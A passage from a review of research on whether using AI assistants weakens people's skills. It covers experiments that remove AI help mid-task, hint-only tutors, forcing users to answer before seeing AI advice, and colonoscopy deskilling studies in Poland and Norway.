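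The table compares the designs. The last two columns concern use of the service, since none of these trials measured unaided performance at work.

| Design | Cost to the user | Compliance | Use after the break ended | Tried with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete break from one service for 2–6 weeks, paid | Loses everything the service offers; with AI, tasks may take longer | Facebook, 2018: accounts inactive on 90% of checks. AI: 70% of those assigned confirmed as fully compliant | Facebook, 2020: 23% less over almost two months. AI: less in surveys, no significant change in ChatGPT records | Yes |
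| Giving up a phone, or its internet, for 1–2 weeks | Loses maps, email and other online services on the phone | About a quarter blocked the internet for at least 10 of 14 days | Without a phone for a week: 25 minutes a day less than controls after four months (self-reported) | None known |
| An hour less a day for 1–2 weeks | Small, and easy to continue | 85% on at least 9 of 14 days, by diary | 44 minutes a day less than controls after three months in one trial; no significant difference after four months in another (both self-reported) | None known |
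| Payment for each hour saved, for 3 weeks | Users choose how much to give up | Use fell by 39% | 19 minutes a day less at first, then 12 | None known |
| Self-set time limits | Small; users can postpone or change them | 78% still had effective limits in the last weeks | Not tested; use was 16% lower while limits were available | Partly: the University of Calgary is testing a block that users can override |
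| Pause before an app opens | A few seconds each time | Users turned back on 36% of attempts | Not tested; the pause stayed on | None known |

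## What people can do just after AI help is removed

The break trials described so far measured mood, attention and later use. They did not test whether AI weakens skills, and if it doesn't, there is no loss for a break to reverse. Other researchers have tested this by letting people work with an AI assistant, taking it away, and comparing their unaided performance with that of people who never had it. The people who had used AI did worse in some of these experiments and better in others.

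### Fractions and reading after ten minutes with AI

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, a randomly chosen group had an assistant based on GPT-5, and the control group had no help. The researchers had already given the assistant each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

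People who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 73% in the control group. This gap of 0.42 SD would move an average person from the 50th to about the 34th percentile. The assistant group also skipped 20% of these problems, compared with 11% in the control group. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low perseverance because wrong guesses carried no penalty.

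This experiment had a flaw that favored the control group. The researchers removed people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with the assistant could meet the second requirement by copying its answers, so the researchers removed 41 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 people in the AI group. The control group therefore lost many of its weakest members. If everyone removed had solved one in six of the last problems, including them would shrink the gap from 16 percentage points to about three. One in six was the highest score on the first 12 problems that still led to removal. Some of those removed failed only the attention check and might have done better, so the real gap was probably larger than three points.

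Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and ran a second experiment with 667 people. This time they excluded people based on three easy problems that everyone attempted alone at the start, which removed about 12% of each group. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to those three problems, then took it away before the test, so both groups lost something from their screens. The gap was much smaller. The AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%, a difference of 0.19 SD, or about one problem for every six people. The AI group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

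The third experiment used reading passages from practice materials for the SAT, a US college entrance exam. After five questions with or without the assistant, 168 people answered three more alone. Those who had used AI got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the control group got 89% right and skipped 1%. Liu and colleagues counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passage in that time.

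Giving up explains only part of these gaps. By a rough calculation, the gap in each experiment would have been about two-fifths smaller if the AI group had skipped problems no more often than the control group and had solved the extra problems at the same rate as those it attempted. The rest of the gap came from wrong answers to problems people attempted.

The losses were largest among people who had used the assistant to get answers. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said that this was their main use, and they solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group, which solved 77%, while the 12% who said they had ignored the assistant solved 89%. Ignoring an assistant is unlikely to make anyone better at fractions, so these people were probably more motivated or more able to begin with. The people who copied answers may likewise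 have been less motivated from the start. All these groups scored similarly on the three easy problems, but such a short test would miss many differences.

### Developers learning a new library

The fraction problems relied on something participants had learned at school, whereas Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something new. They recruited 52 software developers who used the programming language Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

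The group with AI scored about 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to the summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, enough to move an average developer from the 50th percentile to about the 23rd. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance, although four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time on the second program.

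The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors while writing their programs and had to fix them alone, which gave them practice for those questions. More than half of all the developers had been coding for at least seven years. Developers without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so experienced people can also learn less about a new tool when they use AI.

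Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers using the assistant and sorted them into six groups. The times are for both programs together.

| How the developer used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
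| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The developers who asked only about concepts scored about the same on the quiz as those without AI and were slightly faster. This suggests that people can use an assistant without learning less, but each group had only two to seven people, and the developers chose how to use the assistant. Those curious enough to ask why a piece of code works would probably have done well on the quiz anyway.

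The study also shows how hard it can be to keep people off AI. In an early pilot, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about 25% still did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment site and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use outside help, so some of their participants may have had help during the test, which would make the comparison less reliable.

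### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite with 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont. The students had 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a short essay. The researchers let a randomly chosen group use AI and gave them a ChatGPT account, which about two-thirds used. The others had the same introductory reading and the web. Supervisors watched both groups, and all the students then took a five-question test without any resources.

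On a test taken without help, students previously given access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 SD) higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later, both groups took a longer test with new questions, again without help. Both had forgotten some of the material, but the AI group still scored 5.1 points higher. This was also 0.27 SD, because scores on the longer test varied less. The students also wrote a second essay unaided. Graders who did not know which group a student was in rated the AI group's essays higher for style and relevance, though the gain in overall quality could be due to chance.

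Cheating may have inflated the AI group's gain on the first test. Students in that group were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the test's rules, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for at most about a third of the gain. Copied answers are unlikely to explain the group's lead a week later on different questions.

How students used ChatGPT mattered here too. About half of its users worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and about a third had it do the work for them. The second group's first essays were much better than those of students without AI (by 0.54 SD), but their unaided essays a week later were only about as good (a difference of 0.02 SD). ChatGPT had made these students look more able than they were, but it had not harmed their ability.

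Much of the difference between this study and the developer study is probably due to which work the AI replaced. The Middlebury students with AI spent about 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, and the test was about the topic they were reading about. The developers who had AI write or repair their code skipped the work that the quiz tested. Incentives also differed, since the students could win money for correct answers, while the developers received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as possible. Contractor and Reyes also warn that their students studied for a fixed time. Many people use AI to finish sooner, and a student who learns more per minute but studies for half as long may end up knowing less.

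Gains are not unusual in this research. Contractor and Reyes compare their estimate with 22 others from 13 randomized experiments and find an average gain of 0.18 SD, although the estimates include a loss of 0.19 SD among high-school mathematics students with unrestricted AI. Some of the studies tested specially designed tutors, so the average does not describe ordinary chatbot use. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI on a business problem answered questions about it immediately afterwards without help. The researchers found no harm, and less-educated participants did slightly better than those who had worked alone. But the questions did not test whether people could solve a new problem.

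### Three reasons for a drop

Suppose the assistant goes down in an accounts office and three people fail to write the same spreadsheet formula. The first joined last year and has always had the assistant write her formulas, so she never learned how. The second wrote them himself for ten years but has since forgotten how. The third could work it out, but she is annoyed, expects an answer in seconds and gives up after one attempt. A test that morning would give all three the same score, even though the third still has the skill.

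Nobody in the developer study had used Trio before, so the people with AI scored lower because they learned less, not because they had lost a skill. The Middlebury students also started with little knowledge of their topics.

The fraction experiments are harder to interpret because people without AI can end up ahead by improving, even if nobody else gets worse. Ten minutes of copying answers cannot weaken arithmetic skills that someone learned over years of school. But people without AI did get more practice, and Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because performance improves with practice. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, found that participants who never asked for AI help improved substantially between a first and a last unaided round. In the last round, they solved 3.86 items a minute, compared with 3.42 for those who had asked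 for help.

Practice is less likely to explain the reading result. Five passages are unlikely to teach an adult to read better, so the people who had used AI were probably trying less hard or had been thrown off by losing it. Liu and colleagues suggest this might happen because working alone feels slow and laborious after an assistant has answered in seconds, or because people who have not struggled with any problems have a poorer idea of what they can manage. The experiments did not test either explanation.

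None of these experiments could detect the loss of an established skill. That would require testing people who already had the skill, letting them use AI for months or years, and testing them again. The colonoscopy research, which studied experienced doctors, comes closer to this.

A break would help the three people in the accounts office in different ways. The employee who never learned formulas would benefit most from working without AI while she is learning them. The developers who had no assistant in effect took such a break for half an hour. They scored 15 to 17 points higher on the quiz than those who had one, and took only about two minutes longer on average.

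The man who has forgotten how to write formulas would probably relearn the skill faster than he first learned it. These experiments don't show how long that would take, because they included nobody like him.

The woman who gave up might be fine after a morning without the assistant. She might also cope better with a planned break than with an outage, because she would know to allow more time. But these benefits may not last. If ten minutes of easy answers can make unaided work feel too slow, ten minutes with the assistant after the break could do so again.

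### Separating the cost of removal from a loss of skill

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes two measures that keep these explanations apart. His subject is people who use AI to check whether claims are true, but the measures would suit other skills. The first, which he calls tool-removal cost, compares people's performance with and without the tool at the same stage:

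tool-removal cost = average score with the tool − average score without it

An analyst whose reports score 90 with an assistant and 70 without it has a tool-removal cost of 20. This does not mean that she has lost any skill, because she may have scored 70 before she ever used AI. The second measure looks at what earlier use of the tool did to later unaided work:

transfer effect = average later score after practicing with AI − average later score after another activity

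Both scores in this comparison come from unaided tests on new material, after a delay. If the analyst scores 70 after a month of working with AI but would have scored 75 after a month of working alone, the transfer effect is −5. She could still have improved. If she began the month at 68, she gained 2 points with AI, compared with the 7 she would have gained alone.

Trattner recommends two comparison groups, one that practices without AI and one that spends the time on something unrelated. Liu and colleagues included only the first group in all three of their experiments. A group that spent those ten minutes on an unrelated task would have helped show whether AI users merely missed out on practice or did worse than people who had not practiced at all. The second result would point to frustration or reduced effort.

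### Tests days or weeks later

Retesting people later helps rule out brief frustration as an explanation for the results, since it should have passed by then. Contractor and Reyes cite two studies besides their own that measured what people retained, and both found gains of 0.41 SD. One tested cover-letter writing 24 hours later, and the other tested the ability to modify code after a week.

*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 college students for a month. They did creative tasks over several days, some with ChatGPT and some without. Those with ChatGPT did better for five days, but when they worked without it on days 7 and 30, their performance was back where it had started, with no sign of lasting damage to their creativity. However, their ideas had become more alike while they were using ChatGPT, and stayed that way without it. The students might have remembered the same suggestions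 or picked up the same way of approaching the tasks.

The most relevant study for working professionals involved 133 patent lawyers at 11 law firms. According to Riva and colleagues, some of them had an AI drafting assistant for three months, and then everyone was tested on revising a document unaided. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better on average than those who had not, while junior lawyers showed no average gain. If three months of AI use had worn away the seniors' skill, they should have done worse. The juniors' drafts had improved more than the seniors' while they had the assistant, so the size of the improvement with AI was a poor guide to how much they kept without it. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, a plan filed in advance in the AEA RCT Registry for what appears to be the same project, describes tests of drafting and critiquing patents, repeated after three months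 and marked by raters who do not know who had AI.

On the American Arbitration Association's podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz described a trial in which law students who had used AI early in a piece of legal work did better later, even without it.

Evidence of harm over longer periods comes mainly from schools. Trattner describes a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, in which students who took up AI got higher homework marks but lower marks on closed-book exams, including entrance exams. A brief drop in performance could not explain a gap that appeared across exams over many months. But the students were still learning the material, so the result fits better with skills failing to form than with existing skills fading. The researchers did not randomly assign students to use AI, and their estimates depend on the assumption that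 students who took it up at different times were otherwise comparable.

Another study in Trattner's review followed people for four weeks as they discussed with an AI whether claims were true. They judged claims more accurately with its help, but their accuracy before getting help did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims just after using it fell from week to week. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so it is unclear whether the assistant caused the decline.

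These retests measured what people could do after using AI, but not the effect of a break. The Middlebury students could use any assistant for their other coursework during the week between tests, and nobody asked the lawyers to take a break from AI and practice. To show that a break restores a skill, researchers would need to find people whose unaided performance had fallen, then assign some to practice without AI, some to go without AI but not practice, and the rest to carry on as usual. If only the practicing group recovered, practice would be the likely reason. If both groups without AI recovered within a few days, they had probably never lost the skill.

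## Restricting AI within a task instead of stopping

People who want to protect a skill can keep using an AI assistant while still doing the part of the work that builds the skill, for example by asking for hints instead of answers or writing a first draft before asking for help. This restricted use is the main alternative to abstention. A student who asks an assistant why her proof fails still has to repair the proof, so she gets both help and practice. During a break from AI, she would practice without help and might stay stuck. Too little help can leave students stuck, while too much can replace the thinking they need to do to learn. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) recounts that the learning researchers Koedinger and Aleven named this problem the assistance dilemma in 2007.

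### Asking for hints or for answers

In the second fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, the loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who had mainly asked for answers. Working alone afterwards, they solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%, while the 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%.

This does not show that hints would have protected the answer-seekers, because people chose how to use the assistant. They also reported how they had used it after the test, so a bad result may have influenced their answers.

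The control group, which solved 77%, must have included people who would have asked for answers if they could, but nobody can identify them. If the assistant made no difference to people who asked for hints or ignored it, the answer-seekers would have scored about 75% without it, which means it lowered their scores by about 10 percentage points. If it also lowered the hint-seekers' scores, its effect on the answer-seekers was smaller. The data fit both possibilities.

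In ordinary courses, selection bias can make AI look worse than it is because, as *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* points out, struggling students may ask for more help. It can also make restricted use look better than it is. In *Beyond Access* (2026), a study of an undergraduate statistics course, students who used AI with guidance scored 23 points higher on one quiz taken without AI than students who did not use it. But the researchers grouped students by their actual AI use, so the guided group may have contained the more conscientious students.

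### A tutor that holds back the answer

A fair test of an AI assistant that gives hints has to assign people to it at random. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in fall 2023. The school assigns students to its ordinary classes at random, and the researchers divided about 50 classes among three groups. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took a closed-book exam with similar problems.

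The groups differed only during practice. One had its textbook and notes. Another also had a GPT-4 chat program that worked much like ChatGPT. The third had the same model with extra prompting for each problem, including the correct solution, the mistakes teachers expected, and an instruction to offer hints without revealing the answer.

Unrestricted GPT-4 raised practice grades by 48%, and the hint version by 127%. On the exam, the students who had practiced with unrestricted GPT-4 scored 5.4 points (17%) lower than those with only books, who averaged 32 out of 100. That difference is about 0.19 SD, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 42nd percentile. The students with the hint version scored 0.4 points below the book group, a difference that could easily be chance.

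The hint version therefore removed the harm, but its users, who had more than doubled their practice grades, did no better on the exam than students who had worked from a textbook. By a rough calculation from the published margin of error, any benefit was probably smaller than 0.08 SD. Students misjudged these effects. Those with the hint version believed they had done better on the exam, and those with unrestricted GPT-4 did not think they had learned less.

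The two versions differed in accuracy as well as in what they withheld. When Bastani and colleagues sent the unrestricted version the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Wrong answers might have misled students, but the researchers think copying did more of the harm. Students did not do clearly worse on an exam problem when GPT-4 had tended to get the matching practice problem wrong. Current models make far fewer such mistakes, but accuracy alone does not prevent the harm. Liu and colleagues gave their assistant every solution, and its users still did worse afterwards.

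Some AI tutors have produced learning gains. Riva and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which 194 physics undergraduates learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from a class built around active exercises. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* reports that students did about 0.15 SD better on a final exam when the order of their practice questions was personalized. Both groups had the same AI tutor, so the gain came from the order of the questions and does not show that students learned more with AI than without it.

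### Making help expensive, or making its use visible

Another way to restrict AI is to charge for it. Wu, Belem and colleagues tested this in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, with 124 people who solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order according to five rules. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes with optional AI help, then alone again. Each solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents in the first two rounds. Each request for help revealed the correct place of one object and cost 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another. A third group had no AI.

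People who paid the lower price asked for help 6.67 times on average, compared with 3.33 times at the higher price. The difference is in the expected direction but would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In the last round, all three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had paid the lower price took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for those who had paid the higher price and 92 for those without AI. Because people were randomly assigned to a price, this is evidence that cheap help slowed people's later unaided work and that a slightly higher price prevented the slowdown. Each group had about 40 people, so the study needs repeating.

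The researchers also wanted to know what kind of AI use goes with learning. A high score in the last round doesn't answer this, because the person may have been good at puzzles from the start. Their statistical model treats ability as something nobody can observe directly, with accuracy and speed as imperfect signs of it. It estimates each person's ability in the first round and how much it had changed by the last:

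ability at the end = ability at the start + change

change = average change + a × ability at the start + b × solo share + individual variation

Solo share is the fraction of time on each puzzle that a person worked before asking for help. The coefficient on starting ability, *a*, was negative (−0.53), so people who started out weaker tended to improve more. The coefficient on solo share, *b*, was positive (0.125), so people who worked alone for a larger share of the time also tended to improve more. On the model's scale, a person with average starting ability and average solo share improved by about 0.67, compared with about 0.79 for someone with the same starting ability and a solo share one SD above average. How often people asked for help had no relation to how much they improved.

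These findings about solo share are correlational. Wu and colleagues set the price, but people with the assistant decided how long to try before asking. People who enjoy puzzles may both try longer and learn faster. The estimate is also fragile. Its plausible range runs from 0.002 to 0.246, and the range included zero when the researchers added the price groups to the model.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) compared penalizing people for requesting full answers from an AI assistant with informing them about how they used it. In August 2026, 704 people in Britain practiced ten fraction problems and then solved six alone. The assistant offered guidance by default and gave a full answer only on explicit request. After each problem, some participants saw a short note on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. Others earned 10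 points for a correct answer they had reached alone or with guidance, but 1 point if they had requested the full answer. Some had both the notes and the points, some had the assistant with neither, and a control group had no AI.

By a rough calculation from the published group averages, people who saw the notes requested the full answer on about 12% of problems, compared with 16% for the other AI users, and solved about 66% of the test problems, compared with 60%. The points changed neither result, perhaps because they were not worth any money. The control group solved 65%, so the notes, like the hint tutor in Turkey, only brought people back to the level of those who had worked without AI.

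People with the plain assistant solved 62%, slightly fewer than the control group, and the difference could be chance. The loss may have been so small because the assistant gave full answers only on request, and only 39% of them ever asked for one. Having to ask may itself be a mild restriction. The researchers had also warned everyone with an assistant that they would take the test alone.

### Answering before the AI does

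Hints and prices suit people who are learning. People who already know how to do a task and use AI for advice risk accepting bad advice. Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and planned pauses to interrupt snap judgments. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. One version for AI makes users commit to an answer before they see the advice.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal and choose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly three-quarters of the time. Some people saw its advice at once, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing it.

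When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time. The figure was 48% with the three forcing designs, which made people answer first, wait or click a button before seeing the advice. On the same questions, people found the right ingredient 49% of the time with no AI, 27% with a forcing design and 8% with immediate advice, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Over all the questions, including those where the AI was right, the forcing designs did no better than immediate advice. Answering first was not significantly better than waiting or clicking a button.

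Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design worked and how much people liked it. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, although those two differences could be due to chance. People who rated a system highly on trust and preference tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so satisfaction surveys are a poor guide to which design to choose. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who do not. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much disruption can lower performance and trust.

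Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. When participants decided alone first and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with them, they were right 93% of the time, not significantly better than when they saw the verdict from the start.

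Participants resisted bad advice better when they decided first, accepting it in 0.9% of all decisions, compared with 2.1% when they saw the AI's verdict immediately. But in another 1.9% of decisions, they made the same mistake as the AI on their own, so no warning about a disagreement appeared. Answering first therefore doesn't protect people who make the same errors as the AI.

Whether to start without AI also depends on how much time people have. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) asked 393 Americans to write an essay justifying a decision on a civic question, using conflicting documents. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use an AI chatbot at different points. The essay scores mainly reflect the number and quality of valid arguments.

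| When the chatbot was available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Memory of the documents, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

Among people given 10 minutes, those who had to start alone and got the chatbot late wrote the worst essays. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, though no two groups' essay scores differed significantly. People who had 30 minutes and no chatbot remembered significantly more of the documents than people who had it throughout.

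Among people given 30 minutes, those who worked alone before using the chatbot made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. An analyst who gives up AI for a day loses this check on one-sided drafts unless a colleague provides it.

### Restriction compared with a break

In the Turkish trial, the students who practiced with only books had in effect abstained from AI. Those who practiced with the hint tutor did just as well on the exam and much better on the practice problems. This is the best evidence for restricting AI instead of taking a break from it, because it shows that restriction can protect a skill as well as abstention does while people learning something new get more done.

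But somebody has to design the restriction. The teachers in Turkey wrote a solution and a list of common mistakes for each practice problem, which nobody can do for a report that an analyst has yet to write. AI companies offer general versions, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode and Claude's Learning Mode, which guide students with questions. Maier and colleagues note that people can get around such limits when an unrestricted assistant is also available. Earlier research also found that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them depend on the system more. A break needs neither a teacher nor the AI company's cooperation. An employer can block the assistant for a day, but would find it hard to tell whether an employee had thought about a problem before asking the assistant.

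People can also restrict themselves by writing a draft before asking AI for help. This rule is easy to set up, but it depends on self-control when the deadline is closest, and people who set time limits on their apps often postponed those limits. The results from the 10-minute essays suggest that wanting to break the rule is reasonable when time is short. A break from AI has the same drawback, but it affects everything a person does that day, including tasks that exercise no skill she wants to keep.

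Restricted use at work also lets people practice judging the AI's advice. If a company asks employees for a first answer before showing them the advice, it can keep those answers as a record of how well they perform without AI. An insurer, for example, could see whether its claims handlers' first decisions were getting worse from year to year. The record would be imperfect, because people may put less effort into a first answer when they know help is coming.

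All of these experiments lasted between a few minutes and a school semester, and most participants were students or online volunteers. None tested whether restricting AI preserves a skill that someone has practiced for years. An experienced lawyer needs to draft some contracts herself more than she needs hints about how to do it, and she could do that on AI-free Fridays or by drafting every fourth contract alone. Researchers could compare these schedules by randomly assigning experienced professionals to one or the other, with the same number of unaided drafts in each, and testing everyone without AI after several months. A third group that worked as usual would show whether either schedule preserved skill.

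## Doctors who lose AI support: colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

Hospitals record what doctors find in each colonoscopy, so researchers can check whether experienced doctors lose a practiced skill after they start using AI. In Poland, doctors who had become used to AI did worse on the days they worked without it. In Norway, researchers gave doctors AI, took it away, and found that they performed about as well as before they had it. The two results have different implications for anyone planning breaks from AI, but both studies have weaknesses.

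### The task and the software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, then slowly draws it back while searching the bowel wall for small growths called polyps. Some polyps, known as adenomas, can turn into cancer over years, so the doctor removes them for a laboratory to identify. Polyps are easy to miss when they are flat, tiny or hidden behind folds.

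The standard measure of how well a doctor searches is the adenoma detection rate:

adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma ÷ all colonoscopies

A doctor who finds adenomas in 28 of 100 patients has an adenoma detection rate of 28%. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop colorectal cancer later. The rate also depends on the patients, because adenomas are more common in men and older people.

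The AI in these studies, called computer-aided detection, analyzes the video as the doctor works and draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether it is one. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomized trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% for doctors without it.

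### Poland: AI on some days and off on others

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. During the trial, AI was used on randomly chosen dates, and the system switched on or off automatically. The researchers used past records to compare ordinary diagnostic colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each center after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the system.

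The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before they started using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The margin of error for this drop of six percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors no longer found adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would once have found one. Most doctors' rates fell, and four rose.

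Detection of the most dangerous growths did not show the same decline. Doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods (0.062 and 0.063), and cancers in six patients before and eight after. These findings are rare, so the study could have missed a modest change.

On AI days, the same doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%. AI seems to have added three percentage points to the detection rate, judging by the days without it in the same months. The rate with AI was still three points lower than in the autumn before, though that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials may overstate the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison group may have been doing worse than they did before they started using it. Zhou considers this hard to support without checking whether those doctors in each trial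 had used AI before.

### What else changed in Poland

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI, so anything else that changed between autumn 2021 and the following winter could have caused the drop. One large change came on January 1, 2022, when Poland suspended its national screening program. The centers filled the spare capacity with diagnostic patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

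Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload might have tired or hurried the doctors. That is possible, but the study counted only diagnostic procedures. If these replaced screening procedures, the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the study's count did.

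The change in patients is probably a bigger problem. People from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas than the autumn patients. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. But the researchers did not know why more than a third of patients in each period had come, so they could not fully adjust for each patient's risk of adenomas. Zhou adds that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera. Doctors who hurry this step find fewer adenomas, with or without AI.

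The drop was uneven across the four centers. Subtracting from the published totals shows that detection without AI fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at one center, from 29.4% to 21.0% at another, from 22.9% to 19.0% at a third, and from 21.7% to 20.9% at the fourth. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. This could explain why the centers with the highest initial rates fell furthest, but it is a poor explanation for the overall drop because nobody chose the four centers for their high rates that autumn.

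The lower rate on AI days is also a reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. If something about the patients or the work had reduced detection in general, the rate would have fallen on all days, and AI would have made up part of the difference on the days it was on. That explanation fits the figures about as well as a loss of skill does.

### A lost skill or a changed habit

Even if AI did cause the drop, it is unlikely that these doctors had forgotten how to find polyps. The analysis includes 734 AI-assisted procedures, or about 39 for each doctor. Even counting the early procedures that the researchers left out, that is very few compared with the more than 2,000 each doctor had done in their career. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors had changed their habits.

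Eye-tracking experiments support this. Budzyń and colleagues cite one in which people's eyes traveled a shorter distance over the colonoscopy image when AI was marking polyps. A doctor who has learned to wait for AI to mark polyps may keep waiting when it is unavailable. In a similar mammography experiment, readers found fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), a group of Dutch doctors and a philosopher, offer a milder interpretation in a letter on *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They call the change skill reallocation, meaning that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practice that part less and pay more attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. In their view, this is harmful only if hospitals let doctors' own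 detection skills lapse, leaving nobody able to cope when the AI is missing or wrong. The Polish study cannot show whether its doctors got better at anything else.

A break would probably undo a changed habit faster than it would rebuild a lost skill.

### Norway: AI for a while, then none

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics all performed colonoscopies first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Each aimed to do at least 100 in each phase. Six doctors were experienced (more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies) and seven were less experienced (between 100 and 1,000). Together they did 5,013 procedures.

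The researchers instead measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. The doctor judges the size by eye against an instrument of known width, so there is no wait for laboratory results.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

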